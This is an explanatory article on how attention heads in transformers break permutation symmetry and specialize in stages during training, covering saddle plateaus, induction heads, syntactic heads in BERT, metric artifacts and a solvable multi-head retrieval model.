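# How softmax attention heads specialize in stages during training, and why redundant heads remain

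## Attention heads and the symmetry between them

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, most often text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models now use it. Each attention layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which have the same structure and work in parallel, and the layer combines their outputs. At the start of training, the heads in a layer differ only in their random starting weights, and any of them could come to serve any function. During training, some heads specialize by aligning with different useful features of the data, often one after another and alongside sudden improvements in the model's abilities. Other heads stay redundant, so removing them causes little loss of performance.

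### What one head computes

Before a transformer processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of D numbers, with D = 512 in their base model. The network's layers update these vectors in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading the vectors, computing a result and adding it back to them. Only the attention layers move information between tokens, while the feed-forward layers between them process each position separately.

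A head consists of four matrices, and training adjusts the numbers in them. The query matrix W_Q, the key matrix W_K and the value matrix W_V each turn a token's vector into a shorter one, 64 numbers long in the model of 2017. To update one position, the head takes the query q of that position and compares it with the key kⱼ of every token j by a dot product (multiply the entries pairwise and add). Division by the square root of the key length d gives the score:

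sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

The division keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where it hardly responds to training. The softmax is the function that turns the L scores of a sequence into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_L))

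In this example, a sequence has three tokens and the keys have length 4, so √d = 2. The query is (2, 0, 2, 0) and the three keys are (1, 1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1). Their dot products with the query are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing these by √d gives the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

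The head then averages the value vectors using these weights. With values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the result is (0.755, 0.335), which is mostly the first token's value. The fourth matrix, the output matrix W_O, converts this average back to the full length D. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices determine which tokens the information comes from, while the value and output matrices have the separate job of determining what information moves.

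Softmax weights are positive and sum to one. They depend only on the differences between scores, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 therefore give the same weights as −98, −99 and −100, and three scores of −100 give each token a weight of one third. A head cannot set all its weights to zero when a sequence contains nothing relevant, though it can still contribute little if its value vectors are small or cancel each other.

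One head yields one set of weights per position, and so one average. A position that needs information from two places for two purposes would get a blend, which is the reason Vaswani and colleagues gave for using several heads at once. Their base model had eight per layer, each with matrices of its own. Because each head works with vectors of 64 numbers instead of 512, the total cost stays close to that of a single full-sized head. They described the layer as stringing the eight results together and multiplying the long vector by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as cutting the large matrix into eight blocks, applying one block to each head and adding:

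layer output = head₁ + head₂ + … + head₈

### Training, plateaus and saddles

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model it is usually large when the model assigns low probability to the token that really comes next; for simpler tasks it can be the squared distance between the output and the correct answer. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights and repeats:

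new weights = old weights − γ × gradient

The number γ is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses a batch of examples instead of all the data, which makes the gradient somewhat noisy. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The loss seldom falls at a steady rate. A plateau is a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes, and one common cause is a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although the loss still falls in some directions. A saddle is shaped like a mountain pass, which is the lowest point along the ridge and the highest point on the path between the valleys. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, x and y, and its loss near a saddle at x = y = 0 is 1 + x²/2 − y²/2. With a learning rate of γ = 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0.001, training runs as follows.

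| Step | x | y | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.500 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.007 | 1.007 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.999 |
| 60 | 0.002 | 0.304 | 0.954 |
| 70 | 0.001 | 0.790 | 0.688 |
| 75 | 0.000 | 1.272 | 0.191 |

The loss first drops quickly towards 1 as x shrinks. Between steps 20 and 40 it changes by less than 0.01, and someone watching only the loss might conclude that training had finished. Then it collapses. Nothing sudden happens to y, which grows by ten per cent at every step from beginning to end; it is simply too small at first to affect the loss. A start at y = 0.0001 would lengthen the wait by about 24 steps, and from y = 0 exactly the descent would never leave the saddle. (The formula holds only near the saddle, since a squared error cannot fall below zero.)

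Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014), in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points slow the training of large networks more than poor local minima do, and that the plateaus around them give the false impression of a minimum. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), which extends that work, adds that gradient descent moves away from a saddle along directions in which the loss decreases, but that the escape can be slow because the surrounding region is flat.

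### Swapping two heads

Because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, their order has no effect. If head A contributes (0.4, 1.0) at some position and head B contributes (0.3, −0.2), the sum is (0.7, 0.8). If the two heads swap all four of their matrices, their contributions trade places and the sum stays the same, at every position and for every input. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write out the general case, in which permuting any number of heads only reorders the terms of the sum. The four matrices have to move together. Swapping only the query and key matrices would pair A's choice of tokens with B's values, which would generally change the output.

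Reordering the attention heads in a layer, along with their matrices, leaves the layer's output unchanged for every input, so the loss is unchanged too. This property is called permutation symmetry. Eight heads have 40,320 possible orders, so every setting of a layer with eight different heads has 40,319 others that compute the same function. Each layer's heads can be reordered independently, so the six encoder layers of the 2017 Transformer have about 4 × 10²⁷ equivalent settings. Whole layers cannot be reordered this way, because each works on the output of the one before. *LEMON* (2026) points out that some models save memory by letting groups of heads share part of their matrices, and individual heads can then be swapped only within their group.

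The loss is symmetric under swapping heads, and training never removes this symmetry. Even in a trained model, two heads with completely different functions can exchange places without affecting the output. Training does change whether the heads resemble one another. For attention heads, symmetry breaking means that small initial differences grow until replacing one head with a copy of another, with the rest of the model left unchanged, alters the model's behavior.

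### Why identical heads stay identical

The symmetry has a consequence for learning. Let u stand for all the weights of one head and v for all the weights of another, with the rest of the network fixed for the moment. Swapping them leaves the loss unchanged:

loss(u, v) = loss(v, u)

If both heads have exactly the same weights w, a small change δ to the first head gives loss(w + δ, w). By symmetry, this equals loss(w, w + δ), the loss after the same change to the second head. Since this is true for every small δ, the two heads have equal gradients. Gradient descent therefore subtracts the same amount from both, which leaves them equal, and the argument applies again at the next step. The argument holds whatever the other weights are, so the two heads stay identical throughout training even though the rest of the network is updated at the same time.

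A small task illustrates the drawback of this. Each sequence has three tokens, one of them relevant. The relevant token has value 1, the other two have value 0, and the correct output is always 1. Each token also has a mark, which is 0 for the irrelevant tokens and, for the relevant token, +1 in half of the sequences and −1 in the other half. Each of two heads has a single trainable number, u or v, and scores a token by multiplying that number by the token's mark. The layer returns the average of the two heads' outputs, and the loss is the squared error averaged over both kinds of sequence.

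With u = v = 0 every token gets a weight of one third, so the output is 1/3 and the loss 0.444. If both heads move to 2, they put 0.787 of their weight on the relevant token when its mark is +1 and only 0.063 when it is −1, and the loss rises to 0.461. If one head moves to 2 and the other to −2, the average weight on the relevant token is 0.425 in every sequence and the loss falls to 0.330. The point u = v = 0 is thus a saddle, since the loss rises when the heads move together and falls when they move apart.

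Two copies that start at u = v = 1 receive the same gradient, 0.0037, so they stay equal as they move slowly back towards zero, and their loss never falls below 0.444. A pair that starts at 0.01 and −0.01 begins with almost exactly that loss, but with a learning rate of 1, the difference between the two heads grows by about five per cent per step while it is small, and they eventually split. Splitting requires both an initial difference and a task in which moving the heads apart lowers the loss.

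In practice, heads differ at the start because their weights are usually initialized randomly. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), which studies a mathematically solvable model of head training, initializes each head as a vector of D independent random numbers with mean zero. The ordinary hidden units of a neural network also need to start out different. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, a section of the online textbook D2L, describes a hidden layer of two units whose weights all start at the same constant. The layer behaves as if it had a single unit, and the noise of SGD does not separate the two because both see the same batch. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, would separate them. Whether it would also separate identical heads depends on where it is applied. Vaswani and colleagues applied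 it to the output of the whole attention layer, after the heads' contributions had been combined, so it affects two identical heads in the same way.

Sagitova and colleagues list both initialization and SGD updates as sources of the asymmetry that lets heads specialize. This is consistent with the textbook, because two heads in their model can align equally with every useful feature and still differ in irrelevant directions. Such heads are not exact copies, so the same noisy batch can push them differently. They also prove that in idealized training without noise, heads with equal alignments stay equally aligned.

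### From interchangeable heads to specialized ones

Researchers connected plateaus with interchangeable parts before the transformer existed. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) describes 1995 studies in which physicists calculated how the hidden units of small networks learn and found plateaus connected with the units' specialization. Later geometric work traced whole families of plateaus to redundant hidden units. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extends the idea to attention, where training passes from one saddle to the next and the network learns solutions that need progressively more units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, says that the relationship between head specialization and saddle-to-saddle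 training is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

Symmetry explains why heads can stay alike for a while and why they need a push to separate. It doesn't explain why they specialize one after another, when a layer with eight heads could in principle split into eight jobs at once, or what determines the order. Since all heads are equivalent at the start, something else must make a model learn one job before another, and the obvious candidate is the structure of the data. The order matters in practice because training stops when the computing budget runs out, and as Rawal and DeWeese note, whatever has not emerged by then is missing from the final model.

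The three-token task may help explain why some heads stay redundant even after long training. Even if its two heads move as far apart as they can, the loss only approaches 0.25. This is because in each sequence, one head gives nearly all its weight to the relevant token, while the other returns an average of the two irrelevant tokens because it cannot give zero weight to everything.

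## Staged specialization observed in language models

A stage of training is a period in which a model changes in one main way, such as learning which word tends to follow which. Researchers find where one stage ends and the next begins by saving copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and measuring each one. Three kinds of measurement can show a sudden change. The loss is the model's error averaged over many thousands of tokens. Capability tests score a single ability, such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Structural measurements describe the heads themselves, such as how much weight a head gives to a particular token. A sudden change in one measurement does not imply a sudden change in the others, so the evidence for staged specialization depends on which measurements each study recorded.

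### Induction heads

The best-known case involves induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier and the text reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head gives a high weight to the earlier "Dursley" and makes it a more likely prediction. This requires a second head, called a previous-token head, in an earlier layer, which adds information to each position about the token just before it. The induction head can then look for positions whose preceding token matches the current one. A standard one-layer model cannot combine heads in this way.

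Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, analyzed 34 transformers during training and recorded all three kinds of measurement. For structure, they showed the models random sequences of tokens repeated twice, to rule out memorized phrases, and scored each head by the weight it gave to the token that induction would predict. For capability, they measured in-context learning, or how much the model gains from having more text to look back on, by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th.

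In models with more than one layer, the drop in loss from token position 50 to position 500 was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until training had covered about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had reached about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared during the same period, and the training loss curve had a small bump, the only place where its fall sped up. The one-layer model showed none of these changes.

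Predictions for single words changed as expected if induction heads were responsible. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text. A general improvement would explain the first change but not the second.

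This evidence still shows only that the two changes happen at about the same time, and Olsson and colleagues listed reasons for caution. They had only about 15 checkpoints for each large model, so it is less surprising that two changes fall in the same interval. The two changes could also have a common cause. For instance, the models may have learned at that point how to combine layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together.

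### What determines when induction heads form

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens looked like a fixed amount of reading, but later work has shown that it depends on how the model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models from scratch on only 1 billion tokens each, and induction heads formed in most of their setups. They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences per training step, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens per sequence. Their main measurement was structural: the highest score of any head on repeated random sequences. They fitted straight segments to its curve and took the first bend as the moment of emergence. The number of steps before that moment followed a simple rule:

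steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the rule predicts that the heads appear after about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences per batch, it predicts about 780 steps, or 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore make the heads appear after fewer steps but more tokens. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and model size made no significant difference.

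Whether induction heads form at all depends on the content of the training data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text with realistic word pairs. They controlled the frequency of repetition, meaning how often a token A recurs after an earlier pair A, B, and its reliability, meaning how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not with the two values exchanged, although both texts contain the same share of repeated pairs (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). A rare but reliable pattern is therefore more useful for forming these heads than a common but unreliable one. The team also trained models on text in which the current token had no influence on the next one. The score used to detect induction heads showed none in these models, even with very frequent and reliable repetition, though other measurements showed partial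 copying behavior.

In these experiments, induction heads formed in fewer training steps when contexts were longer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts slowed their formation in a synthetic task. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that context length has several effects. A longer context supplies more tokens per step and, in natural text, more repetitions, but it also makes the relevant token harder to find. The balance between these effects can differ between tasks.

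Models whose heads emerge earlier do not always perform better after training. At a context size of 1,024, increasing the batch from 4 to 64 sequences made the heads emerge earlier and lowered the final loss, but increasing it further raised the final loss.

### Syntactic heads in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, and some of its heads come to connect grammatically related words. One head may link nouns to their adjectives, and another may link verbs to their objects. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this pattern syntactic attention structure. They trained BERT models with different random starting weights and measured loss, attention structure and grammatical ability at successive checkpoints. They measured structure as the share of words for which the best heads point to the correct grammatical partner. They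 tested ability with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The model passes an item if it rates the acceptable sentence higher.

To date a sudden change without relying on the eye, they searched for the checkpoint t at which the curve f bends upward most sharply:

bend(t) = [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If a score is 0.20, 0.21 and 0.35 at three checkpoints spaced Δ apart, the bend at the middle checkpoint is 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13.

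The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The structural measure rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise afterwards, while the loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues found this order in each of their runs. The loss alone would not have shown that the heads changed before the ability did. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) compared BERT models trained on datasets of different sizes and found that the same kind of head also emerges as the amount of training text grows.

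### Stages that the loss curve hides

Most changes in a model are too small to show in the overall loss. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) grouped training examples whose losses changed in similar ways and found sudden improvements within these groups while the total loss fell smoothly. Examining the shape of the loss around the current weights can also reveal hidden stages.

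Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a quantity called the local learning coefficient. It describes how quickly the set of equally good weights shrinks as one becomes stricter about what counts as equally good. Take a model with one weight w whose best value is 0. If the loss rises as w², the weights within 0.01 of the minimum loss lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 narrows this range tenfold. If the loss rises as w⁴, the same change narrows the range only from ±0.316 to ±0.1. In general, for a small tolerance ε and apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

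volume of good weights ≈ constant × ε^λ

The exponent λ, called the local learning coefficient, is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A low value means that many small changes to the weights barely change the loss, so it takes less information to specify a set of weights that works. Researchers therefore also read λ as a measure of complexity. Nobody can calculate the volume directly in a real network, so researchers usually estimate λ by taking many small random steps around the current weights, with a pull towards low loss and towards the starting point, and measuring how far the loss rises on average.

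Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient while training a language model with two attention layers, no feed-forward layers and about 3 million parameters. They marked a stage boundary wherever the coefficient's curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in behavior and structure within each stage.

| Steps | Change in predictions | Change in heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one | None reported |
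| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens | Future induction and previous-token heads begin to work together |
| 6,500–8,500 | None reported | Previous-token heads strengthen |
| 8,500–17,000 | In-context learning appears | Induction heads form |
| After 17,000 | None found | None found |

The heads that will later cooperate in induction begin to use the same directions in the token vectors thousands of steps before the cooperation is visible in their attention patterns. λ falls during the third stage, so by this measure the model becomes simpler while its previous-token heads are forming. Hoogland and colleagues have no full explanation for this and note that existing theories of staged learning describe only increases in complexity. They found that training divided into similar stages in runs with other starting weights, but they report only that the changes in λ and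 in the model happen at the same time, and the causal link has yet to be tested.

The local learning coefficient of the whole model does not show which head is changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refines it in two ways. The weight-refined version varies only the weights of one head and holds the rest of the model fixed. The data-refined version calculates the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as code. Combining the two gives the complexity of one head with respect to one kind of data.

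In the same two-layer design, the weight-refined curves of the heads started close together and then separated. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape alone, the groups matched the heads' functions: attending to the previous token, attending to the current token, induction, or memorizing common token combinations. In the second layer, heads with higher values tended to memorize more combinations, while heads with lower values followed simple rules such as induction.

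Two induction heads ended with almost identical weight-refined values, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Removing that head most harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which confirmed that the two heads had taken on different roles. Counting induction heads would have made the two look like duplicates. The weight-refined value can show that heads have differentiated, but finding what each one specializes in requires comparing values across kinds of data.

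The method's mathematics assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and nobody knows the true values for a transformer. Wang and colleagues therefore rely more on the order of the heads' values than on the values themselves.

### Changes of role in larger models

Small models without feed-forward layers are easy to analyze but differ greatly from the models in ordinary use. Several studies since 2025 have instead used Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models with published training checkpoints. However, the earliest OLMo checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues point out that induction heads have probably formed by then.

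In these studies, heads acquire functions at different times, and those functions can change. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that in OLMo-7B, general-purpose heads appeared first and heads for retrieving particular facts appeared later, while some heads switched types or became inactive. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) followed function-vector heads, which help a model pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Many of these began as induction heads and lost that behavior as the new one grew. The study found no function-vector heads that turned into induction heads.

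This result limits what the early work on induction heads can explain. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls at later positions in a text, and proposed that induction heads account for most of it. Learning a task from examples is a different ability, and the heads most important for it in the finished model may be former induction heads.

The order in which structure and ability appear also varies. In BERT, the syntactic heads came before the grammatical ability. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examined grammatical agreement in Pythia-1b and in ten runs of Pythia-410m with different seeds. Apart from some outlying runs, the models first learned the correct behavior, and the mechanism behind it shrank to a small number of components only later. The most important head changed during training in Pythia-1b and in six of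 the ten smaller models. Whether structure comes first therefore depends partly on whether one dates it by its first appearance or by its final, compact form.

A head's layer limits how it can specialize. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, many heads in later layers came to attend mainly to the first token of the text, but no head in the first two layers did so at any sampled checkpoint. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compared an early, a middle and a late layer of Pythia-1.4B and found that heads in the middle layer diverged from one another fastest. These differences between layers are consistent with the symmetry described earlier, which makes heads interchangeable within a layer but not between layers.

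### Whether the choice of metric creates the jumps

Some sudden improvements may come from the way researchers score a model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this objection in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, scores such as exact match can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time. At 0.8 it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 0.95, 60 per cent.

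The objection does not account for every case. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already found that the jumps remained on three text-generation tasks when scores gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some smooth metrics measure the wrong thing, because a model can assign a higher probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice test without getting better at telling it from the wrong ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as cases where the jumps persist.

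That debate compares models of different sizes, whereas staged specialization concerns one model over time. The same objection applies to any capability test with a pass mark, but it can be partly answered with measurements of heads. The induction score is an average of attention weights and has no pass mark, yet it rises abruptly. Aoyama and colleagues compared it with two measures of whether a model can complete a repeated pair. The average rank of the correct token improved abruptly at about the same time as the induction score. Accuracy, which counts only the cases where the correct token ranks first, rose slightly later, so in this case the pass mark delayed the jump but did not cause it.

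The evidence from BERT needs more care because its structural measure gives credit only when the correct word receives the largest attention weight, a threshold that could make gradual change look sudden. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis with continuous metrics and still found the transitions. To check whether the choice of horizontal axis was responsible, they also replaced the number of training steps with the size of the model's weights, and the transitions still appeared.

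Softmax can turn steady growth in a token's score into a steep rise in its attention weight, so even an average of attention weights can make gradual change look sudden. For example, if a head chooses among 50 tokens and 49 of them have a score of 0, raising the other token's score from 0 to 2, 4, 6 and 8 raises its weight from 0.02 to 0.13, 0.53, 0.89 and 0.98. Most of the increase occurs between scores of 2 and 6. A sharp rise in attention is a real change in what the head passes on, but it does not prove that the network's parameters changed suddenly.

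Averaging can also hide jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that in a copying task, the probability of the correct token rose sharply at different steps for different test sequences. An average over many such sequences would rise gradually. Despite the different timing, most models relied on many of the same heads for different sequences.

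### From coincidence to cause

To show that heads cause an improvement, researchers have to change the heads and observe the result. Olsson and colleagues first did this by altering the architecture so that each head could mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it, in a proportion learned during training. This let a head match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, in-context learning developed in one-layer models, where it had been almost absent, and came earlier in models with two or more layers. The result supports a causal role for induction heads but does not rule out additional mechanisms in large models.

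Ablation, which removes heads from a trained model, showed that almost all in-context learning in small models without feed-forward layers depended on the induction heads. The same study had no such test for its large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later removed all induction heads from three models while they predicted artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the model with 3 billion did much worse but remained above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

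Removing a single head gives less consistent results. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head and compared the damage with that from 24 randomly chosen heads. The effect was significant in three models from the OPT and Pythia families but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer did at least as much damage. Other induction heads may compensate for the loss of one, and in-context learning does not depend on attention alone.

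Ablation has a limitation that applies even when the effect is large. It shows that the finished model relies on a head, but not that the model needed the head in order to learn. Chen and colleagues addressed this by intervening during training. They added a term to BERT's loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

This λ is a chosen constant and is unrelated to the learning coefficient. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a collection of general language tasks.

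| Training | Loss on hidden words | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Syntactic attention penalized | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, the upward turn in grammatical ability did not occur, and the final BLiMP score was lower. This effect seems specific to the syntactic heads rather than the result of a generally worse model, because rewarding syntactic attention (second row) worsened the loss and the GLUE score much more but left BLiMP unchanged. The effect is also limited, since the penalized model still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would give 0.5. Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the same abilities.

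The effect of the penalty on syntactic attention depended on when it was lifted. Without syntactic attention, BERT began to improve by another strategy at around 6,000 steps. Lifting the penalty before then allowed the syntactic heads to form, and a model penalized for 3,000 steps was slightly better than one trained normally, although this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. If the penalty lasted much longer, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened. Lifting it during the switch to the other strategy produced the worst models. The two strategies therefore compete, and an early change in the heads can determine which one the model uses.

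Attempts to extend the causal case have had mixed results. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that models predict human reading times best around the point where specialized heads emerge, and then get worse. Suppressing syntactic and copying attention during training prevented only part of the decline. The same study notes a complication in the BERT results. Across 25 runs with different starting weights, models with stronger syntactic attention were not better at grammar. A threshold could reconcile this with the effect of the penalty. When Chen and colleagues rewarded syntactic attention, grammatical ability began to rise before that attention had finished growing, so they suggested that it only needs to reach a certain level. If normal runs all pass that level, further differences in syntactic attention would have little effect on grammar.

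## A retrieval task in which head training can be calculated

In experiments on language models, researchers have to guess which features of the text a head should find, and they don't know how strong each feature is. With artificial data, they can choose the features and their strengths. Sagitova and colleagues designed a task in which a layer of softmax heads has to retrieve one informative token from a sequence of noise. A few equations predict the course of training, but the heads still start out almost interchangeable and can then specialize.

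### Where the task comes from

The task is derived from single-location regression. *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (Marion, Biau and colleagues, 2024) introduced that problem as a model of text in which one word decides the answer. In the paper's example, the last word of a text is either "good" or "awful", and the reader has to judge the mood. In the artificial version, a sequence contains L random tokens, and one of them, at a random position, is shifted along a hidden direction k\*. The correct answer is a number obtained by projecting that token onto a second hidden direction, v\*, so a predictor has to find the token first.

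A linear predictor gives each position fixed coefficients, so it predicts poorly when the relevant token's position changes from one input to the next. For ten tokens, equally likely positions and the noise level used in Marion and colleagues' experiments, their formula implies that the best linear predictor has only about 5 per cent less error than always answering zero. Attention can do much better because it scores tokens by their content.

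Marion and colleagues made the mathematics manageable by replacing softmax with a function that acts on each token's score separately. Softmax links all the tokens through its denominator, which Dohmatob (2025), in *Understanding Softmax Attention Layers*, identifies as the main difficulty for a rigorous analysis. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, kept softmax and changed the scale of the signal. In the original task, the shift along k\* grows with the square root of the dimension D, reaching a length of about 71 at D = 10,000, far above the noise in that direction. Duranthon and colleagues held the signal strength fixed as D grows, so the relevant token stays partly hidden in noise however large D becomes.

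Both studies used a single head, so symmetry between heads did not arise. Sagitova and colleagues added more heads and more hidden directions, and dropped v\* by making the relevant token itself the correct output. Marion and colleagues had linked multi-head attention to tasks in which several tokens carry the information. The newer task still has only one relevant token, but several heads are useful because the features that mark it vary between sequences.

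### The data and the two signals

The data begin with F hidden features, k\*₁ to k\*_F, which all sequences share. Each feature is a list of D independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/D. Its length is therefore close to 1, and any two features are almost perpendicular when D is large. For every new sequence, a random draw selects the position of the relevant token and a set of feature weights θ₁ to θ_F. An irrelevant token consists of D independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The relevant token contains the same kind of noise plus a signal:

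relevant token = noise + θ₁k\*₁ + θ₂k\*₂ + … + θ_F k\*_F

At D = 10,000, the noise in a token has a length of about 100, while the signal in a typical experiment has a length of about 2, so comparing the lengths of tokens is useless. Taking a token's dot product with a feature works much better, because it keeps only the noise along that one direction. The result is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for an irrelevant token and θ_f for the relevant one.

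The flipping signal has two features. The weight of the first is √ν₁ in every sequence, and the weight of the second is √ν₂ or −√ν₂ with equal probability. If both signal strengths are 2, the weights are (1.41, 1.41) in half of the sequences and (1.41, −1.41) in the other half. The first feature is constant, so every head can use it in every sequence. The second corresponds to the +1 and −1 marks in the earlier three-token task, which had no constant feature and no noise.

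In the Gaussian signal, every weight θ_f is a normal random number with mean 0 and variance ν_f, redrawn for each sequence. With variances of 8 and 2, the standard deviations are 2.83 and 1.41, so one sequence might have the weights (3.1, −0.9) and the next (−1.7, 2.0). The features differ only in strength. For more than two features, Sagitova and colleagues spaced the variances evenly between the largest and the smallest, for example 20, 10.5 and 1.

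### The heads and their loss

Each head h has one trainable vector w_h with D entries. The score of token x_j is the dot product w_h · x_j, which softmax turns into the weight a_hj. The head averages the tokens themselves, and the layer averages the H heads uniformly:

output = A₁x₁ + A₂x₂ + … + A_L x_L, where A_j = (a₁ⱼ + … + a_Hj) / H

If a standard head's query is the same for every sequence, it combines with the key matrix into a single vector, so one vector per head is enough. Sagitova and colleagues point to DETR, an object detection system, as a practical case. The tokens in its decoder represent the image, and the query represents an object to look for.

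The loss is the squared distance between the output and the relevant token, divided by D. The output is a weighted sum of the tokens, with weight A_j on token j. The correct weights are 1 for the relevant token and 0 for all others. Let c_j be the correct weight of token j minus A_j. The error, the relevant token minus the output, is then c₁x₁ + … + c_L x_L, and its squared length is the sum of c_i c_j (x_i · x_j) over all pairs i and j.

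For large D this sum simplifies. The dot product of a token with itself, divided by D, is an average of D squared random numbers and lies close to 1. For two different tokens, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, and at D = 10,000 the result is typically about 0.01. Only the terms with i = j survive:

loss = average over sequences of (c₁² + c₂² + … + c_L²)

The loss is now the squared difference between the averaged attention weights and the correct weights, and the contents of the tokens affect it only through the scores. Weights spread evenly over ten tokens give a loss of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, and perfect retrieval gives 0. Catteau and colleagues use the same data model to study limited training sets, but they halve the loss, so the same weights would give 0.45.

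### Why a few numbers describe the heads

Two heads at D = 10,000 have 20,000 trainable numbers between them. The loss depends on these numbers only through the scores. To see what determines the scores, split a head's vector into a part built from the features and a remainder u_h perpendicular to all of them:

w_h = m_h1 k\*₁ + … + m_hF k\*_F + u_h

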